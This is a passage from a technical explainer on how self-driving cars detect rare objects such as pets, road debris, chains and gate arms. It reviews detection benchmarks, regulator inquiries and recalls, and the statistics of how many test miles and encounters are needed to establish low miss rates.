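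OWLv2's pretraining accounts for most of the gain. When Yang and colleagues replaced OWLv2 with a detector trained on nuImages, the score fell from 27.6 to 12.2 for rare classes but stayed at about 80 for common ones. This fairly clean experiment suggests that a detector trained on a wider range of pictures helps rare classes more than another camera detector trained only on driving data.

False alarms and wrong classes also lower the score of 27.6, so, as with the scores for wheelchair users, it does not mean that the detector finds 28% of rare objects. In other ways the test is easier than real driving, because it covers pedestrians only within 40 metres and movable objects such as debris only within 30, while a car at 45 mph needs 44 metres to stop. Even Yang and colleagues, who report separate scores for ten classes, give none for animals.

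FOMO-3D is also too slow to run in a moving car. Yang and colleagues suggest using it to label recordings automatically or training a smaller, faster network to imitate it. *SemLT3D* (2026) applies a related idea to detectors that use only cameras and reports consistent gains in a test over 18 classes.

### Waymo's long-tail dataset

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that Waymo released in 2025, made up entirely of unusual situations. It has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, with video from eight cameras.

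Waymo found rare situations in two steps. First, software searched driving logs using fixed rules and a language model, and sorted the results into 11 categories, such as cyclists losing control nearby or an emergency vehicle blocking the road. Then people reviewed the results and kept about 30%. In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving, the software picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, and about 0.03% of the total remained after the review.

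This percentage, Waymo's criterion of rarity, is roughly one mile in 3,000. That is far more frequent than one encounter per million miles, but it covers all the categories together. Animals are in the category "Foreign Object Debris", which also includes furniture, broken glass, flooded roads and roadside fires. Xu and colleagues give no separate count for animals.

Like active learning, the search can miss animals that Waymo's own software failed to detect, because the search rules rely on labels that the software produced automatically, including detections and tracks. In one category, Waymo used Gemini, a model from its sister company Google, to search the database for particular objects. This could find a horse even if no rule mentions horses.

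The dataset tests driving decisions and measures detection only indirectly. Human raters gave marks out of 10 to three possible paths for the car in each situation. A model's proposed path gets the same mark as a rated path if it stays close enough to it, and a lower mark, with a minimum of 4, if it doesn't. At 25 mph, "close enough" means within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds. These margins are sensible for judging a manoeuvre but large compared with a cat. If the best path stops 2 metres short of a cat, a model that stops 4 metres later would hit the cat and still get full marks.

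### Why animals are especially hard

A car keeps nearly the same shape, but a cat can be tall and thin when it sits, long when it runs and round when it sleeps. The class "animal" also ranges from kittens to horses. Ten species in three postures, seen from four directions in three kinds of light, make 360 combinations, nine times the estimated number of animals in nuScenes.

Most pets are also low enough to be hidden by a kerb, a parked car or the robotaxi's own bodywork. For example, a roof sensor might be 2 metres above the road and 2 metres behind the front edge of a bonnet 1 metre high. Its lowest clear line of sight then drops half a metre for every metre forwards, so it passes over a 25-centimetre-tall cat within 1.5 metres of the bumper. Sensors mounted low on the car can cover that strip, but they would need to point under the car to detect a cat under it.

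Animals can also run into the car's path before it can react. A dog running at 8 metres per second covers 3 metres, roughly the distance from behind a parked car to the middle of the lane, in less than 0.4 seconds. The stopping distances given earlier include half a second before the brakes take effect, so the car would still be at full speed when the dog reached the middle of the lane. Detecting the dog while it was still on the pavement would give the car more time, but only if the planner slows the car for a dog near the kerb.

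A cat under a stationary car poses a different problem, because stopping distance doesn't matter. The car must keep a record that a cat went underneath and has not come out, much as it must keep a record of an officer's signal after a bus has hidden him. It also needs a way to check before it sets off, since a cat can stay there for an hour and passengers won't wait that long. A sensor under the floor would show directly whether the cat is still there.

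### Three collisions in San Francisco

In May 2023 a Waymo car with a safety operator behind the wheel hit and killed a small dog. Waymo said at the time that the system had identified the dog, which ran out from behind a parked vehicle, but could not avoid it. If that is right, the system detected and classified the dog, but too late for the car to stop.

In the autumn of 2025, a Waymo car killed a cat called KitKat. Waymo said the cat ran underneath as the car began to move, but this does not establish whether the sensors had detected the cat beforehand. If they had, the system failed to keep track of the cat or respond to it. If they hadn't, the cat was probably in a place that the sensors covered badly. Neither Globes nor Dagens PS's *Koppla husdjuren* gives enough detail to determine which happened.

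Soon afterwards a small dog ended up under another Waymo car and suffered severe hip injuries. According to Dagens PS, treatment was estimated at more than 300,000 Swedish kronor, which the owners couldn't afford, and a vet put the dog down. Waymo said of both 2025 cases that the animals appeared suddenly and from difficult angles, so the car can't always react in time. This suggests late detection, but Waymo's explanation doesn't include when the system first detected the dog or how fast the car was going.

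Dagens PS notes that opinions differ on whether a human driver could have saved either animal. The dispute resembles the one about the child in Santa Monica, but the public has much less information here because the two news accounts contain little more than the company's explanation.

Waymo's cars have lidar, so these cases also show that lidar doesn't prevent every collision with a pet. But they are weak evidence on whether lidar helps, because the choice of sensor matters most when an animal is in plain view on a dark road, and neither 2025 collision clearly fits that description.

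### The "pet destroyers" charge

On October 12, 2026, nine days after Musk's post about grey kittens, Price (2026) reported in *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’ as robotaxi rivals clash* that Musk had called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" while promoting an update to Tesla's robotaxis meant to detect animals in difficult conditions at night.

Waymo's cars have killed pets, but there seem to be no comparable public figures to show whether they do so more often than Tesla's. Reports of single collisions can't show this either, because the number of collisions depends heavily on how much each fleet drives. If Tesla's robotaxis had the same risk per mile as Waymo's but had driven a twentieth as many miles, one would expect 0.15 Tesla collisions for every three by Waymo, and the chance that Tesla had none would be 86%. A clean record would therefore be weak evidence that Tesla's cars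 are better at avoiding animals.

The two services also kept different hours. When Musk made the charge, Tesla's Austin service closed at 11pm, while Waymo, as Dagens PS points out, operated around the clock. Of the two, only Waymo therefore had cars on the road when pets are hardest to see.

News reports are also an unreliable count of animal collisions. The death of the cat KitKat drew strong reactions from local people, but a stray killed on an empty street at 3am may never appear in any record, whichever company's car hit it. A fair comparison would need each company's collisions and near misses with animals, taken from its own sensor logs, per mile driven by day and by night.

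## Debris and objects that have no class

If a detector misses cats, its developers can collect more recordings of cats, though class imbalance can still be hard to overcome. Debris such as a mattress or a surfboard is harder to prepare for, because nobody can list everything that might fall off a lorry. nuScenes has a debris class, but its 3,016 boxes show only the debris that its cars happened to pass, and other debris may look different from all of these examples.

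In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) note that dataset makers often put debris and other objects without a class of their own in a category like "other object" and leave that category out of the scoring. They cite figures from the US-based AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety that link debris to more than 50,000 crashes, 10,000 injuries and 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014.

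An ordinary classifier has no output for "none of these". It gives every class on its list a raw score, then divides e^score for each class by the total over all classes, so the probabilities add up to 1. If a mattress lying flat gets 2 for "road", −1 for "car" and −2 for "pedestrian", the probability of "road" is 94%, and the vehicle drives on. Real asphalt might get a raw score of 9 for "road", but the division hides most of the difference between the two scores.

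### Anomaly detection

Anomaly detection gives each pixel a score for how poorly it fits the known classes. The crudest score, 1 minus the highest class probability, is only 0.06 for the mattress. The raw scores should work better, since 2 is far below 9. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) compiles results in which switching to raw scores raised average precision from 6.0 to 18.8 on one test set.

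PixOOD, a more elaborate method, compares the image with typical examples of each class. De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, describe its steps:

1. The software cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and a pretrained network turns each patch into a list of numbers.
2. For each of 19 classes, a small network scores how well the patch fits. The software also measures how far the patch is from the nearest of 1,000 typical examples of that class.
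3. It compares this pair of numbers with the pairs from ordinary patches of the class, and works out what share of those fit no better than the new patch. Call this share *F*.
4. The anomaly score is 1 minus the highest *F* among the 19 classes.

If a patch of mattress fits "road" only as well as the worst 2% of real road patches, and fits every other class worse, its score is 0.98. The method needs pictures of normal streets but none of debris. But the kitten in the earlier example covers 8 by 12 pixels at 44 metres, so it could share a single patch with the asphalt around it.

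Other methods have a network redraw the scene using only the classes it knows, then compare the result with the photograph. The network redraws a mattress on the road as asphalt, so the two images differ there. According to de Martino and colleagues, it also redraws complex or repetitive textures incorrectly, which causes false alarms.

Many of the highest-scoring methods train on artificial debris, which developers make by cutting objects out of ordinary photographs and pasting them into street scenes. This can inflate their scores on tests that also use pasted objects. RPL, a 2023 method of this kind, scored 92.5 on a test set of pasted objects but 70.6 on one with real objects.

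### Class-agnostic detection

A car can avoid a mattress without identifying it. Class-agnostic detection often uses an occupancy grid, which divides the road into small cells and stores the probability that something occupies each one.

Suppose a cell has a 1% probability of being occupied, or odds of 1 to 99, and a lidar return from it is ten times as likely if it is occupied as if it is empty. Each return multiplies the odds by ten, so three returns raise them to 1,000 to 99, or a probability of 91%. If a beam that crosses the cell and hits the road beyond it is five times as likely when the cell is empty, two such beams lower the probability to 29%. The calculation assumes that the returns are independent, which is not true of three returns from the same cloud of tyre spray.

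The software also has to estimate where the road surface is. A brick lying flat is 6.5 centimetres high. If the estimated surface is tilted by 0.2°, it is off by 15 centimetres at a distance of 44 metres, more than twice the height of the brick. Developers can discard every lidar point within 15 centimetres of the estimated surface and miss the brick, or keep those points and get false alarms from bare asphalt. Nekrasov and colleagues report that methods for removing the ground are sensitive to their settings and miss many smaller objects. Even with an accurate estimate of the surface, the lidar in the earlier example would put only about two points on the brick at 44 metres.

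Camera software can apply a similar test by finding holes in the area it recognises as road. Yan and Elger fill in the outline of that area and flag whatever lies inside it but doesn't look like road. An object at the kerb makes a notch in the outline instead of a hole, so this step may miss it.

### Open-vocabulary detection

Open-vocabulary detection matches parts of an image to text, as OWLv2 does when a user types the name of an object. Yan and Elger use an older model called CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures. One of its networks turns a picture into a list of numbers, *u*, and another turns a text into a list of the same length, *v*. Their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

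*u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The software multiplies each similarity by a scale factor, typically about 100, and converts the results into probabilities as a classifier does. Suppose a picture of a ladder on asphalt has a similarity of 0.27 to "a ladder", 0.25 to "an empty road" and 0.22 to "a shadow". The probabilities are 88%, 12% and 1%. If nobody put "a ladder" on the list, "an empty road" gets 95%.

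The vocabulary is therefore open only in that people can extend it, and the mattress problem comes back if they forget a word. Yan and Elger's system could have this problem because it uses CLIP to compare each hole in the road with descriptions of 19 familiar classes, and dismisses the hole if any class scores above 80%. Adding vague descriptions such as "an unexpected object on the road" raised average precision from 67.4 to 75.0 on one test set but hardly changed it on the other four.

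Some tests of open-vocabulary methods contain few new classes. *dinov3.seg* (2026) reports the best average score for its method in a comparison that includes SAM 3, a recent general-purpose model. But only 3 of the 59 classes in one of its image collections were new to the method, and none of the 20 in another were. The collections also show general subjects instead of road scenes.

### What the debris benchmarks measure

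The Lost and Found dataset, released in 2016, set the pattern for later tests of debris detection. It contains video, filmed from a car, of objects placed on German streets in clear weather. The test set has 1,203 images and 1,864 marked obstacles. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) points out that these include only nine kinds of object, because many images are frames from the same video. The average obstacle fills 0.08% of the image, about the area of a square 41 pixels wide. The labels count children as anomalies but not adults.

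Chan and colleagues built two new test sets and kept the labels private, so that developers couldn't tune their methods to the answers:

- **RoadAnomaly21** has 100 images from the web, with 26 kinds of unfamiliar object anywhere in the scene.
- **RoadObstacle21** has 327 images with 388 obstacles on the road ahead, including some at night and in snow. The objects are of 31 kinds, such as stuffed toys and tree stumps, but *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) notes that the labels put them all in one category, "obstacle".

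Most results, including average precision, are calculated per pixel rather than per object. The false-positive rate is the share of normal pixels that the method flags when its threshold is set to find 95% of anomalous pixels.

On RoadObstacle21, the best method in 2021 had a pixel-level average precision of 85.1% and a false-positive rate of 0.8%. When Chan and colleagues counted objects instead, requiring roughly a 50% overlap, the same method missed 177 of the 388 obstacles and raised 158 false detections, about one for every two images. The pixel scores are better because large obstacles contribute most of the obstacle pixels, and all the methods had trouble with small ones. Even at a false-positive rate of 0.8%, false pixels outnumber true ones by nearly three to one, because normal road covers 39% of the pixels and obstacles only 0.12%.

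Scores have risen since then. "Fishyscapes" in the table is a set of 100 relabelled Lost and Found images, and all figures are percentages.

| Method | Test | Average precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPL (2023) | Fishyscapes | 70.6 | 2.5 |
| *OoDDINO* (2025) | Fishyscapes | 93.1 | 0.06 |
| Yan and Elger (2026) | Fishyscapes | 75.0 | 11.2 |
| Yan and Elger (2026) | RoadObstacle21, 30 validation images | 93.2 | 0.4 |
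| Small PixOOD, de Martino and colleagues (2026) | Lost and Found, road area only | 87.5 | 1.8 |
| Small PixOOD, de Martino and colleagues (2026) | Lost and Found, whole image | 0.2 | 70.5 |

Yan and Elger claim the highest average precision on Fishyscapes, but their comparison leaves out *OoDDINO*. Their method needs no extra training, however, unlike RPL, which *OoDDINO* builds on. All the scores in the table are pixel-level, so they don't show how many objects each method missed.

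The last two rows come from the same model. Evaluations on Lost and Found normally exclude everything outside the road area, but de Martino and colleagues removed that restriction. The average precision of 0.2% on whole images is barely above the roughly 0.12% expected from random guessing, which is the share of pixels that obstacles occupy. Some of the false alarms may be café chairs or bins that really don't fit any of the 19 classes. A robotaxi operator can use its map to limit the search to the road, but detection then depends on the map being right.

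De Martino and colleagues also made PixOOD faster. On a computer small enough to install in a vehicle, the small version had processed only 4.3 images a second, so a car at 45 mph would travel almost 5 metres between images. They raised the rate to up to 75 images a second by moving the scoring to the graphics chip and optimising the rest. But that speed is for images 640 pixels wide, while the accuracy figures in the table are for images 2,048 pixels wide. In the smaller image, the average Lost and Found obstacle would shrink from 41 pixels across to 13, less than the width of one patch.

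A single image also shows little of an encounter with an obstacle. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) introduces four video benchmarks, including a large new dataset of long image sequences, and compares 11 methods on them. It reports that using earlier frames makes detection more accurate and consistent.

Nekrasov and colleagues made what they believe is the first public lidar dataset for road debris with a label on every point. They drove past objects at up to 50 km/h with a 128-beam lidar and eight cameras. Of their 70 recordings with debris, 68 were staged, and the other two show objects they came across on public roads, such as a bucket on a highway. The networks they tested often classified the debris as something familiar, with high confidence, so software can mislabel an object even when the lidar has measured it. The dataset includes objects up to 150 metres away, but the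 scoring covers only those within 50 metres and with at least about five lidar points. A car can just stop within 50 metres from 45 mph, but not from 65 mph. With the example lidar, a brick would have too few points to be scored beyond about 30 metres.

### The plastic bag and the brick

Detecting an object in the lane doesn't settle whether the car should brake. A plastic bag is harmless, and a brick can burst a tyre or throw the car off course. Let *p* be the probability that the object is dangerous, *C*(hit) the cost of hitting a dangerous object, and *C*(brake) the cost of braking hard for a harmless one. Braking is worth it when

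*p* × *C*(hit) > (1 − *p*) × *C*(brake)

which is the same as

*p* > *C*(brake) / (*C*(brake) + *C*(hit))

If hitting a brick is 99 times as bad as braking needlessly, the car should brake whenever the chance that the object is a brick exceeds 1%, even if it is 98% likely to be a bag. At exactly 1%, braking and not braking are equally bad, because the car would make 99 needless stops for each brick it avoided.

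Most things that blow across a road are harmless, so needless stops can easily outnumber useful ones. Suppose a fleet comes across 10,000 small objects, and its software flags 95% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. The outcome depends on how many are dangerous to begin with:

| | 1 in 100 dangerous | 1 in 1,000 dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Useful stops | 95 | 9.5 |
| Needless stops | 990 | 999 |
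| Chance that a flagged object is dangerous | 8.8% | 0.9% |
| Total cost if the cars brake for flagged objects | 1,485 | 1,049 |
| Total cost if they never brake | 9,900 | 990 |

When one object in 100 is dangerous, braking for flagged objects costs far less than never braking, although 91% of the stops are needless. With the same software, it costs slightly more than never braking when only one object in 1,000 is dangerous. Cutting the share of harmless objects the software flags from 10% to 1% would reduce the cost in the second case to about 149. Class-agnostic detection can't provide that improvement alone, because it detects objects without distinguishing a bag from a brick.

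The harms also vary from moment to moment. With a lorry close behind, the harm of needless braking might be rated 10 instead of 1, which raises the threshold to about 9%. On an empty street, it might be close to zero. The car can also slow down without stopping. Slowing from 45 to 35 mph cuts its stopping distance from 44 metres to 28, which gives the sensors more time to detect whether the object flutters.

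Needless braking has injured people. The American regulator, NHTSA, closed an inquiry into Zoox in March 2025 after a safety recall. *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (NHTSA, 2025) attributes four collisions partly to hard braking by Zoox's software. All four involved a vulnerable road user (someone not protected by a car body, such as a cyclist), and three caused injuries. Zoox acknowledged that its software may have braked unnecessarily hard, through either excessive caution or a wrongly predicted collision. It had updated all the affected cars by November 2024, and the data it gave NHTSA showed that the update had resolved the problem. Driver aids pose the same hazard in vehicles driven by people. *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (NHTSA, 2026) cites 32 reports of automatic brakes reacting to false alarms in Freightliner and Western Star trucks.

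### What driverless cars have hit

*Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) presents NHTSA's analysis of crashes reported between July 2021 and June 2025 in which an automated driving system was active at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. In 144 of them, a car drove forwards into something and no other moving vehicle was involved. Of these, 106 had no safety driver on board, and in 88 of the 106 the car hit a stationary or other object rather than a pedestrian, animal or parked vehicle. About 17% of the 106 crashes involved debris, 12% involved chains, cables or ropes, 10% involved automatic gate arms, and 9% involved animals.

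The presentation contains no safety claims. These counts can't give a crash rate without mileage, but they show why debris deserves attention even at low speeds. In one crash, a piece of debris stuck in a wheel well and caught fire as the car kept driving.

The counts also don't show why the cars hit these objects. The system may not have detected an object, or it may have detected it and treated it as harmless. Better sensors might help in the first case but would do little in the second.

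### The utility pole

Waymo's safety recall of June 2024 is the clearest case of an undervalued object. On May 21, a Waymo car with no passengers was pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix when it hit a wooden utility pole. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) covers 672 vehicles and lists four conditions that had to coincide for such a collision:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
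- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would react to and avoid.

The sensors had detected the pole, because a system can't score an object that it hasn't registered. Waymo doesn't define the damage score in its filing, but the name suggests an estimate of the harm from a collision, like *C*(hit). If the software sets *C*(hit) at 0.01 instead of 99, the braking threshold rises from 1% to 99%, so the car would keep driving unless the software calculated that danger was almost certain.

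The missing road edge mattered because a correct map could have kept the car away from the pole, regardless of the pole's damage score. Waymo changed both the software and the map, and had updated every affected car by June 6. Mapping works well for fixed objects such as poles, but it can't help with debris that has just fallen onto the road, such as a ladder from a van.

### Gates and chains

In May 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Waymo after reports of incidents that included collisions with gates and chains. Later that month, the agency wrote in its *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) that several of the incidents involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

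Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles. The letter had cited seven collisions with chains or gates, and Waymo told NHTSA about nine more, the last on December 11, 2024. None caused an injury. Waymo attributes the collisions to how its system detected the object or how it responded, and doesn't say how many fall under each. Waymo released a software update to fix the problem on November 7, 2024, and had installed it across the fleet by December 26. The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that NHTSA closed the inquiry in July 2025, citing this recall and the one for the pole.

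A chain can be hard to detect even in plain view. At 16 metres, a chain 1 centimetre thick spans 0.04° vertically, while the beams of the example lidar are 0.1° apart. Many beams would pass above or below it, and a filter for stray points might remove the few points that land on it. The asphalt under the chain is clear, so a test for free road surface could also miss the chain. A camera would record a line about one pixel thick but several hundred pixels long, which software could learn to recognise.

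Gate arms are larger, and at least one collision with an arm was probably not a detection failure. According to a December 2024 crash report that Platform Aeronaut reproduces, a Waymo car in Los Angeles stopped for a closed arm. The arm rose to let another vehicle through, and the Waymo car then tried to proceed and hit the arm at 4 mph. The initial stop suggests that the system had detected the arm, but it may not have recognized or anticipated that the arm was coming down.

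### Avride and objects partly in the lane

Cars from Avride, a developer that carries Uber passengers in Dallas, have hit stationary objects that blocked only part of the lane. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), which opened inquiry PE26003 on May 6, covers 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one with an alleged minor injury. Some of the crashes involved other vehicles, and the document doesn't give a separate count of crashes with objects or describe the objects. An operator was in the driver's seat during every crash, so these weren't driverless trips.

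An object partly in the lane can cause a collision even if the system has detected it and rated it dangerous. A car 2.1 metres wide in the middle of a 3.3-metre lane has 60 centimetres to spare on each side. If an object sticks 70 centimetres into the lane but the software estimates 50, the car will hit the object while trying to pass it. NHTSA's document mentions possible "inappropriate assertiveness", which could describe a car that leaves too little margin for such errors, but the agency had not reached a finding.

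Avride filed a safety recall in August for 223 vehicles. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) covers only cars that veered or merged towards vehicles in the next lane. It refers to 21 incidents, compared with 16 in NHTSA's opening document, and does not explain the collisions with stationary objects.

An investigator would need the system's internal records to find that explanation. In its 2024 letter to Waymo, NHTSA asked for video of each incident along with the car's planned path and any other perception data that had influenced the car's decision. Records like these could show whether the system had detected the object before the impact, how dangerous it had rated the object, and where it had placed the object's edge.

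## How much evidence a service area needs

Before a service area opens, the operator's cars may have detected every dog and ladder simply because they have encountered very few. How much this record proves depends mainly on the number of encounters.

### The rule of three

Suppose a detector misses a share *p* of the dogs it meets, and the encounters are independent of one another. The chance that it gets through *n* dogs without a miss is

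(1 − *p*)ⁿ

An operator with such a record wants to know how large *p* could still be. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is the one for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small,

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

By the rule of three, an operator needs about 3,000 encounters without a miss to show with 95% confidence that a detector's miss rate is below 1 in 1,000.

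If the cars meet the class once every 100,000 miles, 3,000 encounters take 300 million miles. A service with 500 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, covers 75,000 miles a day and needs 4,000 days, or about 11 years. The table shows the lowest miss rate that one year without a miss can establish:

| Cars meet the class once every | 500 cars, 150 miles a day each | Fleet driving 2 million miles a week |
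|---|---|---|
| 10,000 miles | 0.11% | 0.03% |
| 100,000 miles | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 miles | 11% | 3% |

A target of one miss in 1,000 is reasonable for some classes of object. If a vehicle encounters a person lying in the road once every 100,000 miles, a detector that misses one in 1,000 of them will average one miss per 100 million miles. If every miss killed someone, these misses alone would nearly match the death rate of human driving, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles on American roads in 2013. An operator might accept a looser target for classes such as cats, where a miss is less serious.

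Good detectors often fail the test too. One with a true miss rate of 1 in 3,000, a third of the target rate, has only a 37% chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without a miss. After one miss, the operator can continue the test, but the detector then needs to reach about 4,700 encounters in total without a second. With two misses, the total rises to about 6,300.

The encounters also have to be independent. Errors repeat when the view and the software stay the same, so thirty encounters with the same dog on the same street provide little more evidence than one.

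An operator can't rely on a detector's own output to count its misses. If a car fails to detect a cat and passes it without contact, it records no encounter, so a detector that misses half the cats would appear to have a perfect record. The operator needs another way to find the misses, such as having people watch a random sample of the video.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, made the argument well known by applying it to road deaths. It uses the formula above, with miles in place of encounters. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars kill no more people per mile than human drivers do, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it lies below a limit, would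 take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo used a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) for their estimates of billions of miles, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which doesn't depend on a bell curve.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving could not supply this evidence before the cars went into service. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009. A fleet that drives two million miles a week can now cover the required 275 million in under three years. But the cars drive those miles while carrying passengers, and everyone on the street shares the risk until there is enough evidence.

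### Light, weather, size and colour

Those 3,000 encounters could all be with pale dogs at noon. If an operator distinguishes four levels of light, three kinds of weather, three sizes of animal and three colours, there are

4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108

combinations. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 for each of them separately takes 108 × 3,000 = 324,000 encounters. At one encounter per 100,000 miles, that is 32.4 billion miles, or more than 300 years for a fleet that drives two million miles a week. Even this assumes that the encounters spread themselves evenly. If only one in 1,000 is with a small grey animal in fog on an unlit road, that combination needs three million encounters to itself.

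Luck also matters more when there are many combinations. If the true miss rate were 1 in 1,000 in all 108, about five of them would still have no misses in 3,000 encounters each.

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of combinations to try. Its simplest form, pairwise testing, requires only that every pair of values appears together in at least one test. Four levels of light and three kinds of weather already make 12 pairs, so there have to be at least 12 tests, and 12 are enough:

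| | Clear | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | small, pale | medium, brown | large, grey |
| Dusk | medium, grey | large, pale | small, brown |
| Night, street lamps | large, brown | small, grey | medium, pale |
| Night, no lamps | small, pale | medium, brown | large, grey |

Every size and every colour appears in each row and each column, and every size appears at least once with every colour.

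The method assumes that each failure depends on only one or two particular values. This is often true of ordinary software, where a program may crash whenever a certain printer is used with a certain paper size, but it is doubtful for cameras at night. The table includes a small grey animal under street lamps, a small pale animal on an unlit road and a large grey animal on an unlit road, but no small grey animal on an unlit road. Size, contrast and light multiply together in the camera's signal-to-noise ratio, so a camera could detect an animal when any two of them are low and miss it when all three are. Covering every combination of three values takes 36 tests, which is still only a third of 108.

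Twelve tests also provide very little evidence about rates. If all 12 succeed, the miss rate could still be 22%. Repeating each test 3,000 times would take 36,000 encounters, a ninth of the original number, though most would have to be staged. Pairwise testing is better suited to finding failures than to measuring how often they happen. Wotawa (2022) likewise presents combinatorial testing as a way to identify critical scenarios.

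Someone also has to choose the factors. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) proposes measures of whether scenarios collected on the road cover all the relevant aspects of an ODD. Adding an aspect makes the list of scenarios more realistic but multiplies its length. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* converts the required test distance into a number of scenarios, and estimates that this is still about ten times as many as developers could feasibly simulate.

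### Types that nobody has recorded yet

All these calculations start from a list, but things that are not on it, such as a llama or a paddling pool, may appear in a service area. The number of kinds of things seen exactly once is a good guide to how many kinds have not been seen yet, which can't be counted directly.

Suppose an operator has recorded 10,000 rare encounters and sorted them into types, and 40 of the types occur only once. Take one encounter out of the pile at random. The chance that its type appears nowhere else in the pile is 40 in 10,000, because this happens only with the 40 that occur once. The next encounter on the road is in much the same position as the one taken out, so the chance that it is of a new type is about

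*f*₁ / *n* = 40 / 10,000 = 0.4%

where *f*₁ is the number of types seen once and *n* the number of encounters. This is the Good-Turing formula. Since a count of 40 can easily be six higher or lower by chance, the estimate is only rough.

At 0.4%, one rare encounter in 250 is of a new type. Waymo kept unusual situations for its long-tail dataset at a rate of roughly one every 3,000 miles. If a fleet has rare encounters at that rate and drives two million miles a week, it meets two or three new types every week.

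Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, split a system's accuracy into two parts, one for well-recorded situations and one for those with too few examples. The same split works for miss rates. Suppose the detector misses 1 in 2,000 objects of known types and half of those of new types. Its overall miss rate on rare encounters is

0.996 × 0.0005 + 0.004 × 0.5 = 0.0025

or 1 in 400, and new types cause four fifths of the misses. Even a detector that never missed a known type could meet the target of 1 in 1,000 only if it detected at least three quarters of the new ones. How well it does on objects it has never met therefore matters more than further improvement on familiar ones. Class-agnostic detection can help here, because an object may be new to the people sorting the recordings without being any harder for the lidar to detect.

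The estimate depends on how finely people sort. If every dog counts as "dog", a dog wearing a veterinary cone adds nothing to *f*₁. Pal and colleagues tested this on recordings from body-worn movement sensors. When they divided 14 activities by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, the same 1,533 recordings produced 78 states, and a larger share of activity fell in states with few examples. With an even finer division, about 95% of activity fell in states with fewer than five examples. They found a similar figure for diagnoses in 275 hospital admissions, but they did not test driving data. A figure for unseen types therefore means little unless the operator also publishes its list of types.

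### Stickers and scenarios

In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) treat the question as a version of the coupon collector's problem, the problem of working out how many packets of football stickers someone must buy to complete an album. Here the stickers are types of traffic scenario, such as a cut-in or an emergency stop, and the total number of types is unknown.

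One way to check whether a list of scenario types is complete is to add an imaginary type with a chosen probability to the types already recorded, then simulate random draws until every type has appeared. Repeating the simulation many times gives the number of recorded scenarios needed for a 95% or 99% chance of a complete set. If the real data contain more scenarios than that and no new type has appeared, the list is considered complete down to the chosen probability.

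They tried this on four sets of frequencies, three of them fictional and one based on American driving data. When they included an imaginary type that makes up 1 in 1,000 scenarios and required 95% confidence, three sets needed between 2,991 and 3,063 recorded scenarios. These totals again follow the rule of three because the time needed to find the rarest type determines how long the whole collection takes. The fourth set needed 46,007 because fifteen of its known types were rarer than the imaginary one.

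*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) applies the method to highway driving and shows, with a given confidence, that a dataset of a given size contains every category more frequent than a chosen probability. This result doesn't cover rarer categories, which can be common when taken together. Suppose there are 1,000 types that each make up one encounter in 100,000. After 50,000 encounters, about 390 of them will have turned up. No unseen type makes up as much as 1 in 10,000 encounters, but the 610 unseen types together still make up about 0.6% of what the cars will meet. The Good-Turing estimate gives the same figure, because about 303 of the types will have appeared exactly once, and 303 / 50,000 is about 0.6%.

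### Koopman's heavy tail

Phil Koopman has argued since at least 2018 that the rare types may be too numerous to catch. In a NASA workshop talk, *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary cars that each have one unsafe surprise per million miles and drive a billion miles in testing.

| | Few surprises | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
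| Share of kinds met in testing | nearly all, about ten times each | 1% |
| Miles per surprise after fixing all of those | very many | 1.01 million |

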